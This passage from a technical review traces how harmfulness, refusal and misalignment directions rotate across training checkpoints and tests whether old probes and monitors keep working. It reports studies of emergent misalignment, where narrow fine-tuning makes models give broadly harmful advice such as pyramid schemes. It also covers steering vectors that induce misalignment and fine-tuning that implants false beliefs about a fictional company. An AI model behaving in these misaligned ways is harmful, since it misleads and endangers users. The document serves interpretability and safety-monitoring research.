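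This run lets us partly separate the effect of cooldown from that of the change of data, because the mid-training mix stays the same between steps 1,000 and 40,000 while the learning rate falls to about a sixth of its value. A turn in a concept direction between those two checkpoints would come from the cooldown and from whatever the model was still learning from the new mix. Pace and colleagues have released the directions, so anyone can measure the angle and compare it with a split-half baseline.

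### Shared drift and shared turns

Pace and colleagues also tracked the class means. These usually moved little between checkpoints, except for a large spike in movement at the start of training and several smaller ones later. The spikes occurred at the same checkpoints for every harm category and for the harmless prompts. Pace and colleagues conclude that much of training changes the whole representation at once rather than one concept at a time.

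A spike like this doesn't necessarily rotate the harmfulness direction. If both class means shift by the same vector, their difference stays the same, and an old probe needs at most a new threshold.

The seven directions also turn together partly because they all use harmless prompts from the same source. If only the harmless mean moves, every direction changes by the same vector. The shared source makes the categories look more alike than they are. If seven harmful means and one harmless mean lie at equal distances from a common centre and at right angles to one another, any two of the seven directions have a cosine of 0.5, even though the categories share nothing.

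With that caveat, the relations between categories changed much less than the directions themselves. Each category's cosine with general harm shifted sharply between initialisation and about step 1,000, then stayed roughly level for the rest of pretraining. Violence and non-violent crime remained close to general harm throughout, while privacy violation remained the furthest away. The angles between pairs of categories were also fairly stable from step 100,000, so much of the later turning may be a shared rotation that a Procrustes alignment could undo. Supervised fine-tuning brought privacy violation and hate speech closer to general harm, which a shared rotation could not do.

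The early change fits the timing of Pythia's turn. Olmo 3 had trained on 4.2 billion tokens by step 1,000, and Pythia's features turned between 1.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. But step 1,000 is the first checkpoint after initialisation in this study, so the change could have happened at any point before it.

Pace and colleagues suggest that training sets the length of the directions early and mainly reorients them afterwards. They also found that the variance within a class fell by several orders of magnitude, mostly in early and middle pretraining. They argue that this could make the classes easier to separate even if the directions hardly turn. However, the class means also moved closer to the origin and the directions shortened early on. A probe does no better than before if everything shrinks by the same factor, so the benefit depends on how much the spread within a class shrinks relative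 to the length of the directions.

### Steering with directions from different checkpoints

To see which directions affect behaviour, Pace and colleagues steered the final Instruct model with directions from six checkpoints. They multiplied each direction by a coefficient between −2 and 2 and had another language model judge whether the responses were refusals, useful answers or incoherent. Without steering, the model refused about 31% of a mix of harmful and harmless test questions.

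Steering with directions from the earliest checkpoints mostly produced incoherent text. These directions were very long, but rescaling them didn't give reliable control over refusal either. From about step 100,000 of pretraining, small coefficients changed the refusal rate predictably. Directions from the post-trained models were much more effective, and even small positive coefficients could greatly increase refusals. Steering in the harmless direction only slightly reduced refusals below the baseline.

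Pretraining directions have a weaker effect, as one would expect after a turn at fine-tuning. If a steering vector is 44 degrees away from the current direction, its component along that direction is 72% of its length, and its perpendicular component, which affects other things, is 69%. Raising the steering coefficient increases both components.

This can't be the whole explanation, because harmfulness and refusal are different concepts. The base model may represent harmful requests well without having learned to refuse them, and fine-tuning then links the two. A direction extracted after fine-tuning may include part of the refusal mechanism, which would make it better at causing refusals even if the harmfulness part hadn't rotated.

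### Reasons for caution

The pretraining checkpoints are spaced unevenly, at intervals of 1,000, then 10,000, then 100,000 steps. Pace and colleagues point out that the boundary inside pretraining falls within an evenly spaced group, so a change in spacing didn't create it. The end of pretraining is a bigger problem because the last checkpoint is at step 900,000, which leaves more than a third of the stage unsampled. Under the schedule, the learning rates over those missing steps add up to roughly five times the total for all of mid-training. If a direction differs between step 900,000 and the start of mid-training, most of that change may have happened before the data changed.

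The sampled checkpoints also miss the end of each cooldown:

| Checkpoint | Approximate learning rate |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, step 900,000 | 0.00009 |
| Mid-training, step 1,000 | 0.00020 |
| Mid-training, step 40,000 | 0.00003 |
| Long-context training, step 1,000 | 0.00019 |
| Long-context training, step 10,000 | 0.00003 |
| Finished base model | 0 |

Only the finished base model has been through a full learning-rate cooldown. The steep rises in learning rate may also explain why AUROC jumped at the start of both later stages in one of the tests, since those checkpoints were taken just after the rate had risen again. Pace and colleagues leave the cause of the jumps open.

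The shift between the base model and supervised fine-tuning is harder to date because there are no checkpoints in between, and it may span two training runs. According to the model card for *OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT Training Checkpoints*, fine-tuning for the Instruct model starts from a model already fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning. OpenEuroLLM's *OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints* lists 45.4 billion tokens and a learning rate of 0.00005 for that earlier run.

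Even so, the directions probably had less room to move in these runs than in mid-training. The learning rates add up to at most 2.1 over the reasoning run's roughly 43,000 steps, compared with about 4.9 for mid-training, and the Instruct run adds only 3,252 steps. Yet the directions turned more in these runs than in mid-training, which suggests that what the model was learning mattered more than how far the learning rate let it move. This comparison assumes that Adam's rescaled updates were of similar size in both stages.

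It is also uncertain how much the directions have to do with harm. In the basic test, AUROC was already very high in the randomly initialised model, which can't know what harm is. The prompts' vocabulary is the likely reason. If an activation were simply the average of a prompt's word embeddings, the difference of class means would be

δ = Σ (p_w − q_w)e_w

where the sum runs over all words, p_w and q_w are the average shares of word w in harmful and harmless prompts, and e_w is its embedding. Random embeddings are enough for this to separate the classes if they use different words.

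Pace and colleagues had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary. At early checkpoints, this lowered AUROC to about 0.6–0.8 in some categories, but AUROC for violence and privacy violation stayed near its maximum even at initialisation. A harder test used pairs of prompts with the same structure, one harmful and one with the harmful content replaced. AUROC on these pairs started near chance and rose over training, so the model learns something about harm. But the directions come from the original prompts and contain signals of both vocabulary and harm. Some of the turning between blocks could therefore reflect changes in how the model represents BeaverTails vocabulary.

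The study covers only one layer of one run. Pace and colleagues chose layer 15 because it gave the best AUROC in the Instruct model. If the model represented harm mainly in a different layer earlier in training, the direction at layer 15 could rotate even if the concept had a stable direction in another layer.

### Separating cooldown from the change of data

A direct test would start four runs from the same pretraining checkpoint, with the same number of tokens and the same batch size:

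| | Original data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Constant learning rate | Ordinary drift | Effect of the data |
| Cooldown to zero | Effect of the cooldown | Both together |

The starting checkpoint should come from the flat part of a warmup-stable-decay run, so that no run begins with a jump in the learning rate. Researchers would then refit the concept directions at evenly spaced checkpoints, measure their angles from the starting directions, and apply a frozen probe alongside each refitted one. Each run needs at least two data orders to show how much the angles vary by chance. Under the settling account, the directions would turn no further in the cooldown run on the original data than in the constant-rate run, but the refitted probes would improve more. If the directions turned much further with both changes than with either alone, cooldown would be making the model more sensitive to the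 new data.

Several published experiments include parts of this design. Dremov and colleagues cooled down a model on unchanged data but didn't measure angles. Ettinger and colleagues held the schedule fixed and changed the data, in experiments they call microanneals. In a typical one, they annealed a model on 5 billion tokens from a candidate dataset mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared it with a model annealed on 10 billion tokens of web text alone.

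In a shorter comparison with 5 billion tokens in total, adding reasoning data raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 18.4% to 26.8% but lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 55.2% to 53.7%. Ettinger and colleagues compared benchmark scores, but concept directions could be compared in the same pairs of models to see whether the data also rotated any of them. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they ran all of mid-training twice with different data orders, then averaged the weights. Comparing the two models from before the averaging would provide a baseline for chance variation at full scale.

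The models in *ArchSpace* (2026) could be used to separate most of the factors within a single run. Its Olmo-style baselines cool down to 10% of the peak learning rate over the last 20% of pretraining. They then go through a separate mid-training stage on long documents, with a short warmup, a flat period and a cooldown to zero over the last 20% of steps. The flat period would show the effect of the new data at a constant rate, and the final cooldown would show the effect of lowering the rate on data the model was already training on. The data would still change at the same time as the sequence length, which goes from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, so a turn in a concept direction at the start of mid-training could come from either change.

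## A direction that turns during fine-tuning

In Olmo 3, harmfulness directions turned most between the base model and its first fine-tuned version, but Pace and colleagues had no checkpoints between the two. Smaller fine-tuning experiments save the model every few steps, so they can show whether a direction turns gradually or all at once. The best-known report of a sudden turn comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave broadly. But the vector that turned was part of a small set of added weights, and it pointed a very different way from the misalignment direction in the model's activations.

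### Emergent misalignment and rank-1 adapters

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect more reliably with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. A model trained on bad medical advice might suggest a pyramid scheme to someone who wants to make money. Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment as the share of answers to harmless questions that a judge model scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment but above 50 for coherence.

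To make the effect easier to study, Turner and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would cause it. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a weight matrix W, the new matrix is

W′ = W + sBA

where B has r columns, A has r rows, r is the adapter's rank and s is a fixed scaling factor. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. For an input x, the adapter then changes the output by

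s(a·x)b

The adapter adds the same vector, b, at every token, scaled by an amount that depends on a. Turner and colleagues placed one such adapter in layer 24 of the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on the last matrix of the MLP. That matrix writes straight to the residual stream, so b acts like a learned steering vector whose strength varies from token to token. This one adapter made 9.5% of answers misaligned after training on the sports data, 16% on the medical data and 21.5% on the financial data. More than 99.5% of answers remained coherent.

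The varying strength may matter. In *emergent misalignment on a budget*, steering vectors derived from single-layer adapters reproduced only part of the adapters' effect on a 32-billion-parameter coding model.

### The bend in the vector's path

Turner and colleagues followed b through training by comparing its movement just before and just after each step t:

c(t) = cos(b₍t−k₎ − b₍t₎, b₍t+k₎ − b₍t₎)

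If b moves in a straight line, c is −1, because the earlier and later positions lie on opposite sides of the current one. A right-angle bend gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1. They found that b turned sharply within a narrow window of training, just as the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) peaked.

The adapter was still too weak at that point to change the model's answers much, so Turner and colleagues multiplied it by a constant at test time. This revealed a sharp rise in misalignment, which they linked to the bend. On their account, the bend sets the direction that causes misalignment, and later training lengthens the vector until the behaviour shows.

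In a course project that repeated the recipe on bad medical advice, the gradient norm peaked at step 142 of 800, and b's path bent at the same time. With b multiplied by five, the share of misaligned answers was 0.5% at step 200, 2.5% at step 300, 10.2% at step 500 and 16.5% at step 600, then levelled off near 17.5%. Most of the rise came well over 100 steps after the bend, even with b scaled up. This is compatible with the account from Turner and colleagues, because multiplying every checkpoint by five still leaves the early vectors shorter than the later ones. Rescaling b to the same length at every checkpoint would separate the effect of its direction from that of its growth.

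The measure c(t) also detects bends in the path of b, which aren't the same as turns in b itself. Suppose b moves along the first coordinate to (1, 0), then moves 0.05 units along the second. The path bends by 90 degrees, but b turns by only about 3 degrees. LoRA training normally starts with B at zero, so b is short early on and can turn easily. As with Pythia's emergent features, some of the apparent turning may be a direction forming for the first time.

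Noise can look like a bend too, because random movements in b's 5,120 dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. If b's steady movement stalls and noise dominates, c rises from near −1 to near 0 even though b hasn't started moving steadily in a new direction. To tell these cases apart, one would need the length of b and the angle between b before the bend and b after it.

### A cosine of 0.04

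In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for a misalignment direction in the activations of the same Qwen model. They took a version fine-tuned on bad medical advice with 336 rank-32 adapters and subtracted its average activation on aligned answers from its average activation on misaligned ones. When they added this difference to the original chat model's activations, up to 50% of its answers were misaligned.

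They then tested whether misaligned models depend on such a direction. They extracted one from a model with nine rank-1 adapters. Removing it from the activations of a model fine-tuned on the sports data with all 336 adapters reduced misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5%. A direction from one fine-tuned model accounts for much of the misalignment in another, even though the two were trained on different data and with different adapters.

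But the rank-1 adapter's b vector had a cosine of only 0.04 with the difference of means at the same layer, an angle of about 88 degrees, even though both vectors cause misalignment. Random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have cosines within about 0.014 of zero and rarely reach 0.04, so this tiny overlap is probably real.

Soligo and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that both vectors contain a shared direction that matters for misalignment, but also a lot that is unrelated. When they removed the difference of means from b, misalignment fell by 30%. Because the two vectors have a cosine of 0.04, this removed only 0.16% of b's squared length, so the shared part has a disproportionately large effect. When they instead removed the difference of means from the residual stream at that layer, misalignment fell by 76%. Much of b's effect must therefore come from its other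 components, even though misalignment still depends on the difference of means.

The second explanation is that the two vectors start out different but have similar effects in later layers. Soligo and colleagues steered with each vector separately and compared the resulting changes in those layers. The changes had a cosine similarity of up to 0.42, well above what random vectors gave. This supports some convergence, though the effects are far from identical.

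Both explanations are possible because later layers don't respond equally to every direction. Suppose they respond only to the first of two coordinates. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 25) then have the same effect, although their cosine is 0.04. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make the general argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Let J be the matrix that maps small changes in the activations to changes in the output scores. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect to a first approximation.

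They also compared steering vectors from two extraction methods, for five traits in two models. The cosines between the two methods' vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the measured behaviour differed little. This is weaker evidence than the algebra, since two vectors that barely affected the behaviour would also give similar results.

A bend in b's path therefore says little about whether the model's concept direction turns. At the adapter's own layer, one can work out how b directly affects the difference between the class means, δ. If ā₊ and ā₋ are the average values of a·x on misaligned and aligned answers, then

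δ′ = δ + s(ā₊ − ā₋)b

If the adapter is equally active on both kinds of answer, δ doesn't change, whichever way b points. Suppose instead that the added term is a tenth as long as δ and at right angles to it. If b then turns by 90 degrees and stays at right angles to δ, the concept direction turns by only about 8 degrees. Later layers could amplify this turn, so the calculation doesn't rule out a larger one there.

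The steering result also suggests that fine-tuning mostly uses a direction the chat model already has. Similarly, *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) found that, in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a misalignment direction taken from fine-tuned models could already be read in the base model, with an AUROC of about 0.89.

One could test for a turn directly by writing a set of aligned and misaligned answers in advance, running them through every checkpoint of a rank-1 run, and refitting the difference of means each time. If the concept direction turned at the bend, the angle between the directions from successive checkpoints would peak there. Using the same answers throughout would keep changes in the model's own writing from affecting the result.

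### When the behaviour changes

Later studies timed the change in behaviour more precisely but did not measure directions. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on flawed medical or mathematical answers and tested it every two steps. With the medical data, the model began making things up from step 2. Malicious behaviour began at steps 14 to 16, after 3–4% of training, and by step 20 its average score out of 100 was 31 with mildly flawed data and 47 with strongly flawed data. With the mathematical data, the model also made things up but showed almost no malicious behaviour.

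Different kinds of misbehaviour can start at different times, so no single step marks the transition for all of them. The step numbers can't be compared directly with those from the rank-1 runs, which used a much smaller adapter. But malicious behaviour began after a far smaller share of training here than in the course project, where the bend came 18% of the way through and the behaviour started even later.

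Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, instead found that misalignment appears late in learning the task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and only two of the open models became misaligned with both random seeds. In the runs where misalignment appeared, the last checkpoint before it had on average already gained 93% of the skill at writing insecure code. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned most of the task by that checkpoint, even though it was only step 8 of 40. A small rise in misalignment could have started earlier, because they counted a checkpoint as safe until it was worse than a model trained on secure code by a statistically significant margin.

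The gradient norm doesn't reliably show when behaviour changes either. *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025) found that behaviour changed well after the gradient norm peaked.

The training loss may be a better guide to misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. None produced a clearly better-aligned model at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their comparisons across models and datasets, misalignment grew as the loss fell. This suggests that how much a model learns from the harmful data matters more than the path it takes during training, at least for the schedules they tried. A direction could still turn suddenly along each path, but they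 didn't look for this.

### Larger adapters and full fine-tuning

The most direct attempt to reproduce the bend had mixed results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on good advice, then on risky advice again. They used either a single rank-1 adapter or rank-32 adapters throughout the model, and computed c(t) with k = 5, leaving out very small movements. The rank-1 adapter's path bent sharply around step 200 of the first phase. In the later phases, c(t) rose and fell repeatedly with no isolated bend, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The rank-32 adapters showed similar rises and falls. Rao and colleagues conclude that the bend isn't a reproducible sign of emergent misalignment.

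The first phase is the closest match to the original experiment, and it showed a bend. In the later phases the model had already been fine-tuned, so if the bend happens when a new, short vector first settles on a direction, it needn't happen again. Rao and colleagues also found that the bend didn't match the change in behaviour, but they compared the bend in rank-1 models with misalignment rates in rank-32 models. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against the bend being a general marker of misalignment than against it occurring in new rank-1 adapters.

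It's also harder to define a turn at higher ranks. For any invertible r × r matrix M,

BA = (BM)(M⁻¹A)

so different columns in B can produce exactly the same change to the model. At rank 1, M is just a number, and the line along which b lies is well defined. At rank 32, the columns can turn without any change in what the adapter does. Principal angles between the subspaces that B spans at different checkpoints would avoid this problem, although they wouldn't show which part of the subspace matters for misalignment.

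Rank also affects whether misalignment appears at all. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on insecure code, misalignment fell as rank increased:

| Method | Misaligned answers | Cosine between activation change and misalignment direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

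The cosines compare the overall change in activations with a fixed misalignment direction, so they measure movement along that direction rather than any turn in the direction itself. Even at rank 1, the change is about 80 degrees from the misalignment direction, so fine-tuning mostly moves the activations in other directions.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had little misalignment at any rank. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of the larger model's answers misaligned. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, tested ranks from 2 to 512 on insecure code and found the most misalignment near rank 50. A rank-1 adapter may therefore be a poor guide to how higher-rank adapters learn the same behaviour.

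One measurement does stay similar across ranks. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked how activations moved along seven fixed directions, such as harmlessness and power-seeking, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Across the finished runs, one axis explained 78.6% of the variation in this movement. The axis was much the same for ranks 4, 16 and 128, and adding full fine-tuning runs turned it by only 8.5 degrees. With full fine-tuning, the movement had reached its full size by step 10, the first checkpoint after the start, so the study would have missed any earlier turn. The seven directions also came from the model before fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether refitted directions would have turned.

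Drake and Eberstadt refit a direction in several fine-tuned models. When they trained the 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code with different random seeds, the misalignment directions were roughly 33 to 41 degrees apart (cosines of 0.75 to 0.84). Sampling error explains little of this difference, because estimates from separate halves of the data agreed almost perfectly. So the same concept can end up along noticeably different directions in different fine-tuning runs. But these comparisons are between finished models, and nobody appears to have shown a misalignment direction in the activations turning suddenly during a run, at rank 1 or any other rank.

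## When a probe fitted before a transition still works

Hardly any studies of these transitions applied a probe from an earlier checkpoint to a later one. Most refitted the direction at each checkpoint or tracked something other than a concept direction.

| Transition | What researchers measured | Size of the turn | Did they test old probes? | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (Pythia, steps 512–2,000) | Crosscoder decoder vectors | Close to 90° on average | No | Most of the features barely existed beforehand |
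| Rest of pretraining (Pythia-70M) | One SAE, applied unchanged at the end | About 44° on average | An old SAE, which failed until a rotation realigned it | The average includes directions that activations hardly use |
| Induction-head formation | Attention patterns and the LLC | Not measured | No | Overlaps with warmup and the learning of word statistics |
| Grokking | Outputs, weights and an attention subspace | Not measured for concept directions | No | A change in strength can look like a turn |
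| Cooldown and mid-training (Olmo 3) | Harmfulness directions | No clear boundary | Only for steering | The data and the learning rate change together |
| Post-training (Olmo 3) | Harmfulness and evaluation-awareness directions | 34–44° for evaluation awareness | Only for steering | No checkpoints between the base model and the first fine-tuned one |
| Narrow fine-tuning | Path of an adapter's output vector | Not measured in the activations | No | The vector was 88° from the concept direction |
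| Reinforcement learning on coding tasks | Scores of frozen and refitted probes | Not separated from lost information | Yes: 0.71, against 0.79 when refitted | The concept also became harder to read |

Researchers have tested old probes directly, but none used a probe from the first few thousand steps of pretraining. The nearest substitute is the transplant in which Stecher and colleagues put step-1,000 directions back into the finished Pythia. That raised the model's loss, but mostly through features that don't represent a recognisable concept.

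### Predicting a model's success from old checkpoints

In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) wanted to track benchmark scores during training without having the model write out answers each time. For each question, they sampled eight answers from a checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and recorded the share that were correct. They then trained a probe to predict that share from the question alone.

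They compared two main designs. The submodel probe is a small transformer that runs alongside the model and takes in its hidden states layer by layer:

z_k = Decoder_k(z_{k−1} + W_k h_k)

Here h_k is the model's hidden state at layer k, z_k is the probe's own state, and W_k is a learned matrix that projects h_k to the size of z_k. The probe's last state gives the predicted chance of success. The probe is nonlinear, but each W_k reads fixed directions in the model's activations, so a large turn in the concept directions could still make the probe fail.

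The LoRA probe is the model plus adapters that make its final hidden state predict success. Using it on a later checkpoint means adding the old adapters to the new weights.

| Probe | Fitted at step | AUROC at that step | AUROC at the final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submodel | 200,000 | 0.764 | 0.751 |
| Submodel | 1,400,000 | 0.771 | 0.778 |
| LoRA | 200,000 | 0.674 | 0.568 |
| LoRA | 1,400,000 | 0.674 | 0.632 |

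These are averages over six benchmarks. On the final checkpoint, the oldest submodel probe scored only about 0.03 below the newest. Liu and colleagues argue that the LoRA probe does worse because its adapters depend on the exact weights they were trained with, while the hidden states change more smoothly. In Apertus-8B, another open model, a submodel probe from step 400,000 scored 0.743 at step 2,627,000, and a refitted one scored 0.786.

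But the earliest Olmo 3 probe comes from step 200,000, when the model had already seen about 840 billion tokens. Pythia's features had stopped turning quickly by about 4 billion. The result therefore applies only to the slow drift later in pretraining and doesn't test whether a probe fitted before the early turn would still work after it.

The probe may also be predicting which questions are hard, and hard questions tend to stay hard throughout training. One of the paper's tests suggests this. Adding random noise to the weights of the step-800,000 model lowered its actual average score from 0.50 to 0.29. The probe still ranked the questions almost as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.76, but it missed most of the drop in the average score, predicting a fall only from 0.52 to 0.46.

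A linear probe would test more directly whether directions persist, but linear probes work poorly on this task. At step 800,000, the linear baseline's average AUROC was only 0.58, even on the checkpoint it was fitted to.

### From a base model to its successors

The clearest results for linear probes come from post-training. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to separate unsafe from safe prompts in four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied each probe unchanged to two post-trained versions of its base model, the developer's chat version and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

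The direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the prompt set used for training and −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set. These changes are roughly in line with the formula linking AUROC to the angle. For classes three noise units apart, the formula gives a drop of 0.004 for a 17-degree turn and 0.024 for a 35-degree turn. AUROC can rise despite a turn if the successor separates the classes more widely.

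Whether a probe still works also depends on where in the prompt it reads. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gave German texts to six base models and their post-trained versions and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. He fitted probes at each layer of one version and tested them on the other. The probes read either the positions of the text itself or the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer.

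He measured the loss in d′, calculated from AUROC. In the equal-noise case, an old probe that is θ degrees off has a d′ of d′ cos θ, so it loses

d′(1 − cos θ)

At the text positions, the average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at any depth. Many of those probes already had the highest d′ the test could measure, so the short chat messages, which were harder to classify, are the better test. The largest loss on those messages was 0.16, which corresponds to the concept direction turning by about 23 degrees if a refitted probe has a d′ of 2.

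At the last position, the average loss in d′ across the upper third of the layers was between 0.7 and 1.9. For a refitted d′ of 2.7, a loss of 1.3 would mean that the direction had turned by about 59 degrees. Refitted probes could still detect authorship there, though in four of the six model families they did so less well than in the base model.

This pattern makes sense if post-training mainly changes how the model answers. Laubrock swapped hidden states at layer 16 between the base and fine-tuned versions of two models. Swapping the states at the text positions hardly changed the models' judgments, but swapping those after the text transferred the difference between the versions in most cases. So a probe for something in the user's text is more likely to keep working after post-training if it reads the activations at the text itself.

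Laubrock standardised each version's activations with that version's own averages and spreads. This favours old probes because it removes many of the shifts that would make their thresholds inaccurate. Running an old probe on the new model without this standardisation could produce more errors than these losses imply.

### Truth probes in models with edited beliefs

A probe's score can also fall because the model's beliefs have changed. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented documents that described a made-up AI company and its assistant as real. They either trained the post-trained model directly or used a method they call grafting, in which they trained the base model and added the resulting weight change to the post-trained one.

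Before the edits, they fitted truth probes to 1,600 true and false statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts. They then applied the same probes to the edited models.

| Model | AUROC, true against false statements | AUROC, real against fictional things |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, unedited | 0.978 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 0.949 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained directly | 0.899 | 0.65 |
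| Llama-3.3-70B, unedited | 0.982 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, grafted | 0.979 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trained directly | 0.939 | 0.82 |

The old probes still separated ordinary true and false statements well. In the directly trained Qwen model, they did much worse on statements about whether things exist, but that model's answers had changed too. It gave the Tyrell Corporation, the fictional company in *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. A probe that tracks what the model believes should now give a higher score to the statement that the company exists, even though that would count as a mistake on the test.

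However, the probe's scores only partly match the model's answers. When asked directly, the edited model affirmed that real things exist as confidently as before, but was much more likely to say that made-up things exist. The probe's average score for real things fell from 76% to 60%, while its average score for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. A general downward shift in the probe's scores, combined with a change in belief, could produce this pattern. Refitting the probe on statements unrelated to the edits would help show how much of the drop for real things comes from a turn in the concept direction.

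### Carrying concepts forward with a learned map

If the old directions no longer work, one can try to translate them. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) did this for seven models, including three sizes of Pythia, in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* They split each checkpoint's activations into components and learned a map from the component strengths at an early checkpoint to those at the final one. They then kept a subset of the early components, used the map to rebuild the final model's activations from them, and put the rebuilt activations into the final model.

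In the median case, the final model's next-token accuracy fell by only 2.7 percentage points. But the squared error of the rebuilt activations was 1.006 times the variance, so they were no closer to the originals than the average activation would be. Evidently, the model's predictions depend on a small part of each activation, or remain mostly accurate even when the activations at a single layer are badly wrong. The 2.7-point drop is best compared with the drop from inserting the average activation itself.

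The results also depended on the choice of components. With two of the four methods, mapping the final checkpoint to itself worked better than mapping the earliest checkpoint to it in all seven models. With the other two, it usually worked worse. Bernas and colleagues acknowledge that success may reflect the map's flexibility as well as continuity in the model. Mapping is closer to refitting a probe than to testing a frozen one.

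A more restricted way to translate a probe is to describe each activation by its similarity to the activations for a fixed set of anchor texts. Rotating the whole space leaves those similarities unchanged. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compared this method with ordinary probes on trivia tasks, using versions of Llama and Mistral with the same number of layers and coordinates. Ordinary probes applied directly from one model to the other had an average AUROC of 0.48, while probes using 300 anchors averaged 0.94. Two separately trained models are a harder case than two checkpoints of the same run.

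### When steering starts to work

A probe fitted before a transition keeps working if the classes still differ along its direction, but steering with a vector from before the transition also requires later layers to respond to that direction in the right way.

She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, studied when steering becomes possible in Crystal, a 7-billion-parameter model from the open LLM360 project. They took a checkpoint every 15,000 steps and briefly fine-tuned each one on dialogue, because the base model couldn't hold a conversation. To find a direction for an emotion, they used pairs of short scenarios, one evoking that emotion and the other a different one. They computed the difference in activations for each pair and took the first principal component, the direction along which these differences vary most. They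 then added this direction to the top ten layers, and ChatGPT rated how strongly the model's response expressed the emotion.

Steering towards anger had no clear effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust took longer, and steering towards them worked less well.

She and colleagues conclude that a model can represent a concept well before anyone can steer it, because earlier checkpoints could already express anger when prompted. But this doesn't show that anger had a linear direction by then. When they projected new prompts onto the anger direction, the results looked like noise before 48% of training, and strong projections appeared in the higher layers only after 68%. By that measure, the direction and the ability to steer with it emerged at about the same time.

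They also found that the cosine between an emotion's directions at different checkpoints dropped suddenly around when steering began to work. The direction may have turned abruptly, but the method could also have produced the drop. As with the attention subspace in grokking, the first principal component can jump when one direction overtakes another in strength, even if neither has moved. The leading components explained similar shares of the variance early in training, so a switch like this is plausible. Using a difference of means to find the directions would avoid the problem.

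The strength of steering might matter too. She and colleagues used the same multiplier at every checkpoint, so if the activations grew or shrank during training, the same vector would have been smaller or larger relative to them. Scaling the vector to the typical activation size at each checkpoint would test this.

Because the directions were refitted each time, the experiment shows when steering starts to work but doesn't test whether old directions keep working. In Olmo 3, directions from step 100,000 onwards could already change how often the final Instruct model refused, though less effectively than directions from the post-trained models.

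### Working out why an old probe failed

An old probe can fail for four common reasons, and each needs a different repair. One can distinguish them by testing the old probe at its own checkpoint and at the new one, then comparing it with a fresh probe fitted at the new checkpoint.

| Cause | Old probe at its own checkpoint | Old probe at the new checkpoint | Fresh probe at the new checkpoint | Repair |
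|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model didn't yet represent the concept | Near chance on held-out examples | Near chance | Works | Refit |
| The direction turned | Works | AUROC falls | Works | Procrustes map, or refit |
| The threshold shifted | Works | AUROC holds, but the wrong share of inputs is flagged | Works with its own threshold | Set a new threshold |
| The probe relied on a surface cue | Fails when the cue and the concept come apart | Fails on the same examples | Fails too, if trained on the same data | Collect better data, then refit |

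A probe with thousands of inputs can fit a small training set perfectly even when the model doesn't represent the concept, so held-out examples are essential. Shuffling the labels and refitting shows what score to expect by chance. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, a probe for whether "herself" or "himself" should follow was right only 63% of the time. Such a probe contains little that could transfer to a later checkpoint, so rotating it or changing its threshold won't help much. If a probe fitted at the new checkpoint fails instead, the concept may have become harder to read there, and another layer or token position may work better.

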